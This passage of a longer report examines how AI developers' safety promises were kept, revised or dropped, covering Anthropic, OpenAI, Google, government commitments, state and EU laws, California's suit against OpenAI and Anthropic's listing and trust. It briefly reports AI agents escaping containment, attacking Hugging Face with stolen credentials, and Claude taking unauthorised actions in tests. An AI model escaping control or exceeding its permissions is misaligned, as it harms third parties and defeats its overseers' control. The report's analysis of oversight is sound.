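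Anthropic postponed the security project's deadline with ten days left, saying it wanted to put the staff on more urgent security work. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, without the physical security controls it had first planned. Both the delay and the reason were public, so this was a revision.

Most of these goals required staff time but would not have delayed a product. Data retention was more closely tied to sales, because some business customers want Anthropic to store nothing, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the promised report but decided not to set a new public goal, which the original wording allowed. It explained that it was already working on the problem and did not need another deadline.

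Three other original goals were not yet due. Anthropic (2026) said it still planned to automate its investigations of cyberattacks and monitor all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to complete a broad set of security improvements by July 2027.

### A threshold met in November

The monitoring goal turned out to be the most urgent, because Anthropic reached its threshold for automated AI research before the deadline. It had redefined that threshold twice during the year. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that progress itself had to double, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, for example, the threshold is a year that multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

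In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) raised the threshold again. To meet it, progress now had to be both twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch research that keeps accelerating, and that this would not be the case if AI's help only offset a slowdown elsewhere.

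That change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the August Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished figures. In the example above, that would multiply effective computing power by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it had not.

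On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It could have kept moving the threshold to avoid this admission. The disclosure gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies assess danger more honestly when the answer doesn't force them to stop. Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to disclose this, since a company selling shares can be liable for hiding important risks from investors.

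The comprehensive monitoring that Anthropic had planned for this threshold was not due for another seven weeks. Version 1.0 required a pause if safeguards were missing at a threshold, but version 3.4 requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its capable rivals are careful. Otherwise, Anthropic can finish the safeguards without pausing.

Amodei wrote the same month that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that is only a statement of intent. The company has still held back at times when no rule clearly required it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it paused the general release of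 new advanced models on 30 November.

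## Safety promises by OpenAI, Google and others, and the laws that now back them

Anthropic's main rivals also loosened safety promises between 2023 and 2026, although most of them had promised less at the start. Comparing them with Anthropic helps separate the effect of its sudden wealth from pressures that every AI developer felt. Google is the most useful comparison because it had no windfall. Its parent company, Alphabet, already had $307 billion in revenue in 2023, and that grew 14 percent the next year.

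### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Few safety promises contain a number, so this one looked easier to check than most.

The promise covered 20 percent of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day. Suppose that was 100 units, and that OpenAI had 1,000 units two years later. It would still owe the team 20 units, or 2 percent of the new total. Because the amount was fixed, the promise became easier to keep as the company grew. It was hardest to keep at the beginning, when ChatGPT's popularity had made chips scarce and OpenAI could have used any chip it gave the researchers to serve customers or train its next product.

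OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" while safety took "a backseat to shiny products". The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week.

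OpenAI had never told the team how it would count the 20 percent, according to Fortune's sources. The figure could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year, so OpenAI never clearly fell behind. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups. But it had promised the chips to a team that no longer exists, and it never announced that it was withdrawing the promise, so the promise counts as lapsed under the four outcomes.

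Money was probably the main cause, through a shortage of chips rather than greed for a particular sum. Leike had lost an internal argument and may have given a one-sided account, but Fortune also reported that the team competed with products for chips and lost.

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It said it would rate each model from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that still rated critical.

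In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. The new version added AI that improves itself to the tracked risks and dropped persuasion, which it left to the company's rules for users. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For example, if a rival released a model with no filters that helps novices make a known biological weapon, OpenAI could relax the filters on a similar model of its own. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that adjusting its requirements did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

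Those conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's October 2024 escape clause, which also covered rivals that had not yet passed a threshold. OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. If several developers have such a clause, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their safeguards, even if each stays a little stricter than the worst developer.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, calling it exploratory. In the second version, from February 2025, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether similar organisations did the same. This condition is broader than OpenAI's because it can apply even if nobody has released a dangerous model. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion,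 the third version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally.

By early 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks that let them do less if others did less, so Anthropic's revisions were typical in that respect. Google adopted its condition without a jump in value comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which supports the explanation that competition alone can loosen a promise. But Anthropic gave up more than Google, which had never built its framework around a firm promise to pause.

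### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violates international norms. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications needed, so it may not have given up much.

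Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. They announced new principles but did not draw attention to the deletion, so the revision was barely an open one. Reporters noticed it by comparing the old page with the new one.

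Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. For Google this was about 0.06 percent of a year's revenue, too little to explain the change by itself. The prospect of much larger military contracts and the behaviour of other companies may have mattered more. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to the US military that November. By 2025 Google was giving up business that its competitors were free to take, and this did not keep AI out of the military.

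### The White House commitments

Companies made some of their promises at a government's request. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, and publish reports on what the models could and could not do, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept these commitments.

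In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for an item if its own documents showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

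The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The results for particular promises varied even more:

| What companies promised | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
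| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government. This is roughly what we would expect if companies keep the promises that suit them anyway. Wang and colleagues recognise that the scores don't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour.

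The scores also measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but never said so would score zero on protecting them. Meta scored 67 percent overall and zero on protecting weights. It had published the weights of its best-known models for anyone to download, but the commitment covered only unreleased weights, and Meta's documents did not show how it protected those. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, though secrecy about security can be sensible.

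The companies with the most money at stake in advanced AI did better than the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. This is evidence against the simple view that larger stakes make companies careless about their promises. But the figures cover only one point in time, and large companies can more easily afford staff to write reports.

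### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four others joined later. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Anthropic made this promise too, and its decision in 2026 to stop promising a pause is hard to reconcile with it.

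By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready in time for the Paris summit, which it said applied to future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. That promise was still in force when xAI missed the deadline in May 2025. It published the new version in August, about three months late.

Google's best-known lapse was publishing a safety report late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all users of the free Gemini app. Google published the model's first safety document, a short one, about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter calling this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the model "experimental" until June and maintained that it had honoured its commitments. In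 the White House text, companies had promised reports for "significant" public releases, and offering a company's best model to the general public seems significant. Releasing the model before the report saved Google only a little time in its race to catch up with OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, grades developers more broadly. In December 2025 its panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. Because the grades also cover conduct that no company had promised, they are better for ranking companies than for judging whether they kept their promises.

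### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained another set of promises when President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The executives at the meeting came from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. SpaceX had taken over xAI earlier in the year.

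The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company's own staff would check that its safeguards worked, outside auditors would check the staff, and the directors would answer for the result. This improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no provision for anyone to check them.

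Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" and adds that the signatories left room for later legislation. In a less respectful Axios article, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

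A company can pass an audit under the accord by following its own controls, even if those controls aren't strict enough. The signatures may also be as uninformative as promises made at a game-show host's request, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers two months before the signing, and refusing to sign would have been embarrassing.

### What the laws require

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law applies in full to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about how well they follow their frameworks,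 or retaliate against certain employees who report dangers.

The law thus makes it an offence for a company to break its promises but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer whose framework requires ten weeks of testing before a release would break the law by releasing a model after six, but probably not if it first changed the requirement to six weeks and published its reasons.

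Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and SB 53 did not prevent it from doing so.

A company that writes and publishes its own safety framework can benefit from vague wording, which leaves room to argue about what the framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack capability as high, and the group said that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against losing control of it. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a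 model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was unclear.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could not have revised that duty, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law.

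The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code set their own limits for acceptable risk in a written framework, but they commit to go ahead with a model only if its risks are within those limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The AI Act binds all five companies, whether or not they signed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

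The maximum penalties differ enormously. OpenAI's revenue in 2025, about $13 billion, gives a sense of their size, though its sales have grown since.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI needed to earn it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 40 minutes, then 2 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

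At that rate, OpenAI earned $250 million a week. If delaying a model for a week cost it just 1 percent of that, or $2.5 million, paying one California fine would have been cheaper than waiting. Alphabet took in just over $400 billion in 2025, so a California fine is little more than a minute of its revenue, while the maximum European fine is about $12 billion. In terms of the self-enforcement condition, the American fines barely reduce the gain from breaking a promise, but the European fine could outweigh it.

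The American laws probably work more by exposing what companies do. A company that skips its own tests now has to hide that from the state as well as the public, and its employees are legally protected if they report it. Exposure helps only if customers, investors or prosecutors care about what comes out.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first large test came on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Bonta had helped to secure the 2025 conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. The case concerns events in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

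California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older and broader laws rather than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

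OpenAI's own promises matter to only part of this. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, sorts the accusations by legal theory, and they depend on the promises to different degrees:

- *Nuisance.* OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers. This would be just as true if OpenAI had never published a word about safety.
- *Unfair practices.* OpenAI developed very capable models without safeguards to match the risk. This too is a duty that the state says every business has.
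- *Deception.* OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its models, and its agents used stolen or false credentials. The accusation about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI had told the public.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But his complaint alleges that the company for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and broke its own internal policies. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

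OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His argument is a better answer to the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless than to the claim that it was deceptive. If every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, a company that told the public it had them under control was still wrong. The number of incidents is a particular difficulty for OpenAI, which acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

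SB 53 may have been a poor fit for this attack. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, whereas the attackers reached five customer datasets. A case under SB 53 could still follow. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced a demand for OpenAI's records, said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law.

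The older laws also allow stronger remedies. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 80 incidents would total $400,000 if each counted once against both defendants. The total could be higher, because courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications about a medical implant individually. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a court to order it to change how it tests models, which OpenAI couldn't revise by publishing a new framework.

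If the deception claim succeeds, public safety statements will become riskier to make. A developer could respond by keeping its promises more carefully, or by promising less and describing its safeguards in vaguer terms. SB 53 limits the second option by requiring large developers to publish something, though not necessarily anything demanding.

Companies that speak openly about the dangers of AI also take a legal risk. Four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its opening pages rely more on the companies' admissions than on their promises. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry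 might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a promise to disclose such risks, and the groups are asking a court to treat such disclosures as grounds for ordering it to stop.

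## Anthropic's stock-market listing: pledged shares and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though they could read its warnings about catastrophe before the listing. On 18 November 2026 the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion, Canelakes reports. Trading began the next day. The company raised another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

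The listing gave Anthropic's shares a market price, which raised the financial stakes of several promises. The founders and many employees had pledged shares to charity, and the company had set aside more. Anthropic had also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial interest in the company, the power to choose most of its directors, so that decisions would not be based on profit alone.

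Little of the pledged stock can be sold or given away yet. A lockup stops most existing holders from selling their shares for a set period after the listing, and many employees also can't give most of theirs away before spring 2027. The table values the pledges at the $83 offering price. The staff figures are adjusted from TechCrunch's estimates, which Canelakes quotes at $95 a share.

| Promise | Value at $83 | What stops a change of mind | When the shares can move |
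|---|---|---|---|
| Founders give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Nothing legal | Some around 17 May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |
| Staff give away pledged shares | About $20 billion | Irreversible once the shares are in a donor-advised fund | By about 17 May 2027 for most holders |
| Anthropic matches the staff pledges | About $46 billion | A written plan, filed with the company's contracts | Depends on the staff gifts |
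| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares, but to an entity it owns | No timetable announced |

Both lockups can end a little early, after the first-quarter 2027 results for most holders and after the third-quarter results for the founders.

### Eighty percent of the founders' shares

Sataua reports that Dario Amodei described the founders' pledge in an essay in January 2026. A month later investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, which would have made the pledge worth very roughly $28 billion. By the listing, the pledge was worth four times that. The founders repeated it in October, after much of that rise, in the S-1, the registration document for the share sale. This is better evidence that they mean it than a promise made only while the shares were cheap.

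The S-1 describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, which makes them statements of intent, the weakest category of promise. This wording doesn't show that anyone plans to back out. The company's lawyers had good reason to be cautious, because shareholders could sue if the company told them the gifts were certain and a founder later changed her mind. But the founders could have bound themselves more tightly, for example by putting the full 80 percent into donor-advised funds before the listing.

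The seven founders hold an average of about 241 million shares each, worth $20 billion at the offering price. Keeping the pledge to give away 80 percent would cost a founder $16 billion and leave $4 billion. If the share price fell by 90 percent, a founder who kept the pledge would still have $400 million. Some Giving What We Can pledgers stopped giving because they lacked the income, but that is unlikely to prevent any of the founders from giving.

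The founders also give up very little control by keeping the pledge. At most companies, founders who give away shares lose the votes attached to them, but Anthropic's founders will hold most of the votes through a single special share. Each founder keeps a say in how to use it as long as they hold at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. If all seven gave away 80 percent of their shares, they would together own about 1.9 percent of the company and still control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Anthropic's chief executive also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The temptation to renege is therefore mostly about money, so a founder who cares more about running Anthropic than about being rich should find the pledge fairly easy to keep.

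The S-1 counts only seven co-founders and does not include Ben Mann among them, so its statement about the pledge doesn't appear to cover him. However, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

The pledge has no deadline, so a founder who still held every share in 2035 could say she would give them away later, as many billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge can. The founders could also give to their own private foundations or to donor-advised funds, where the money could stay for years.

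Outsiders will be able to see some of the gifts, because US securities rules require directors and senior executives of listed companies to report gifts of their shares within two business days. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on Anthropic's board, so the rule will cover them. From November 2027, when the founders' last shares come out of the lockup, anyone can compare what those two have given with what they promised. A year or two without large gifts wouldn't break the pledge, but would make it look much more like the pledges people honour mainly in their wills.

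### The staff match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares and that the company would owe about $53 billion in matches, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. If every pledge is matched at one of these two ratios, about 65 percent of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-to-one match (0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.3).

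The match increases what charities lose if an employee backs out. Suppose she has pledged 10,000 shares with a 3-for-1 match and the price is $83. If she could keep her shares and the company then withheld the match, she would be $830,000 richer and her chosen charities would lose $3.32 million. The match should make employees less likely to back out, because those who signed up for the programme presumably care about the charities.

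Employees who have already transferred shares to a donor-advised fund can't take them back. Those who have pledged shares but not transferred them will first be tested in spring 2027, when they can sell the shares and keep the proceeds.

Anthropic's promise to match donations is firmer than one made only in a press release, because the matching plan is among the material contracts filed with the S-1, according to Rijo. The match is also expensive for shareholders who never pledged anything. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or about 3 percent of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that prospective investors had already seen a non-cash expense for this cost in the accounts. Those who bought at the listing therefore knew about the match, and it would be awkward for them to demand later that Anthropic cancel it.

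### A fund that Anthropic owns

On 18 October, eight days before it published the S-1, Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. It has since contributed 846.8 million shares, so it has kept that part of the promise. Unlike most of the promises in the earlier cases, this one was expensive from the start, since the shares were worth about $50 billion at the last private price when Anthropic announced the fund.

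However, Anthropic owns the whole fund. It set the fund up as an ordinary limited liability company instead of a charity, so the rule that a charity's assets must permanently serve an exempt purpose doesn't apply. Until the fund gives the shares away, Anthropic's shareholders still indirectly own them. Using the shares for something else would be embarrassing, but Anthropic could still do it unless the fund's terms forbid it. How binding the commitment is depends on those terms, and Anthropic has said it will disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

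Anthropic argues that it needs the flexibility to make large donations to nonprofits and also to pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The OpenAI Foundation has less freedom over its stake because it is a charity, and two state attorneys general can check what it does with the money.

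The fund's share of the company can increase as Anthropic's value rises, which works against the usual pattern of promises weakening as the stakes grow. For every 50 percent that the value rises above a baseline, the board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first addition could come at $124.50, when 2 percent of the company would be worth about $45 billion.

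But the board can choose whether to add the shares, so the directors would not break a promise if the price reached $124.50 and they did nothing. Their decision would still be informative, and it could come well before the founders' lockup ends. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November and would have to rise another 42 percent to reach $124.50.

Anthropic has already begun giving away smaller sums, which don't come from the fund. In November it pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local causes, Canelakes reports.

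### Charities that depend on the share price

The stock opened at $111.50 and fell to $87.64 over its first three sessions, reducing the value of the founders' pledge from $151 billion to $118 billion. Because the founders promised a percentage, they owe fewer dollars when the price falls, so the charities could get much less than the headlines suggested without the founders breaking their promise.

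The larger problem is that these gifts could conflict with Anthropic's other promises. At the offering price, the founders' pledge, the staff programme and the fund are worth about $248 billion in total. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety and the shares fell by 10 percent, the charities would lose about $25 billion on paper. People who had planned to spend that money on vaccines could sincerely believe that releasing the model would save more lives than delaying it. Anthropic paused new releases eleven days after the listing, so this is a practical question.

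Anthropic has promised so much of its value to good causes that its leaders and staff have an unselfish reason to want a high share price. This makes profit harder to resist than if only shareholders benefited, and outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether a safety promise was weakened for money. But a founder who expects to keep only a fifth of her shares may be more willing to accept an expensive delay, because she personally loses only a fifth as much when the price falls.

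### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic tells buyers on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The duty that Anthropic describes on its cover page is the ordinary one to balance interests, which lets directors decide how much weight each interest deserves and doesn't require them to put the mission first. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore shareholders' financial interests in decisions on safety and security. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

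Anthropic is blunter about voting power, warning that holders of the shares on sale "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes the company's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings would have a weak case if she complained that Anthropic had given up profit for safety. The S-1 therefore makes it easier for the directors to keep expensive promises, but it doesn't oblige them to. Similarly, Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto never bound it legally.

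Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus tones down Anthropic's mission for investors. He says the company mentions the possibility of human extinction only briefly, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as it can. He also finds that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei used stronger words at the Nasdaq exchange on the first day of trading, when he said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. A prospectus is worded more carefully than remarks like these because the company can be liable for what it says there.

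The listing did make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance these interests. Before it, they needed to hold 2 percent of the company, worth about $30 billion at the offering price. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares. In such a suit, the directors would still have the law's generous protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

### Five kinds of shares

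Anthropic's main answer to the pressure for profit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. It is a Delaware "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of named people. Anthropic designed it with five trustees and gave it a new class of stock, Class T, that nobody else can hold. The trust was to gain power over the board in stages.

For the listing, Anthropic put other special classes alongside Class T:

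| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
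| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If the board keeps the seven seats it had before the listing, the trust fills four and the founders can choose the other three. On paper, the trust's directors could outvote the others and dismiss Amodei.

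The founders' company casts its 50.1 percent of the vote as a majority of its members decides. If there is no majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Four founders who agree can therefore settle any general vote, even if every other shareholder opposes them. New share sales can't dilute this power, although they would shrink an ordinary founder's stake.

### Who can overrule the trust

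A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can amend the Long-Term Benefit Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by people who helped design the trust, calls this "a kind of failsafe" to protect stockholders from the trustees. The designers made the required majority grow over time because they expected a firm commitment to matter more as the technology became more powerful.

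Critics saw the failsafe as a major weakness. AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (2026) described a paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust arrangement. Investors had little reason to use that power in 2023, but much more reason to want it by 2026, when a decision by the trust's directors to hold back one model could cost them billions.

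Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, did not contain the failsafe. Shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private. A few weeks later, the listing led Anthropic to file the agreement as an exhibit to the S-1. People had been asking the company to publish it for three years.

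Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the founders can't do it alone, and staff have a formal part in any such conflict. This is presumably one of the "limited matters" on which Class E stock votes.

The founders' special share would also make it much harder for outside investors to form a supermajority without them. Suppose ending the trust took 75 percent of the general vote. The founders would have 50.1 percent, so they would need another 24.9, about half of what everyone else holds. Outside investors would have at most 49.9 percent, so they could end the trust only if the founders agreed, even though this failsafe was meant to protect investors from the trustees.

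The employees' role recalls the staff revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic's staff wouldn't need to threaten to leave, since they could help vote the trust down. Rijo reports that they would lose their Class E stock if they left for a competitor. Many also own ordinary shares, so if the trust had just halted an important product, the trustees would be asking for support from people whose savings had fallen as a result. But many have pledged much of their stock and joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so they might side with the trustees.

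Shareholders can't end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation on their own either. In Delaware, the board normally has to propose such a change before shareholders vote on it. The founders have enough votes to approve a proposal that needs a bare majority, but they would first have to persuade at least one director the trust had elected.

### The trust's record

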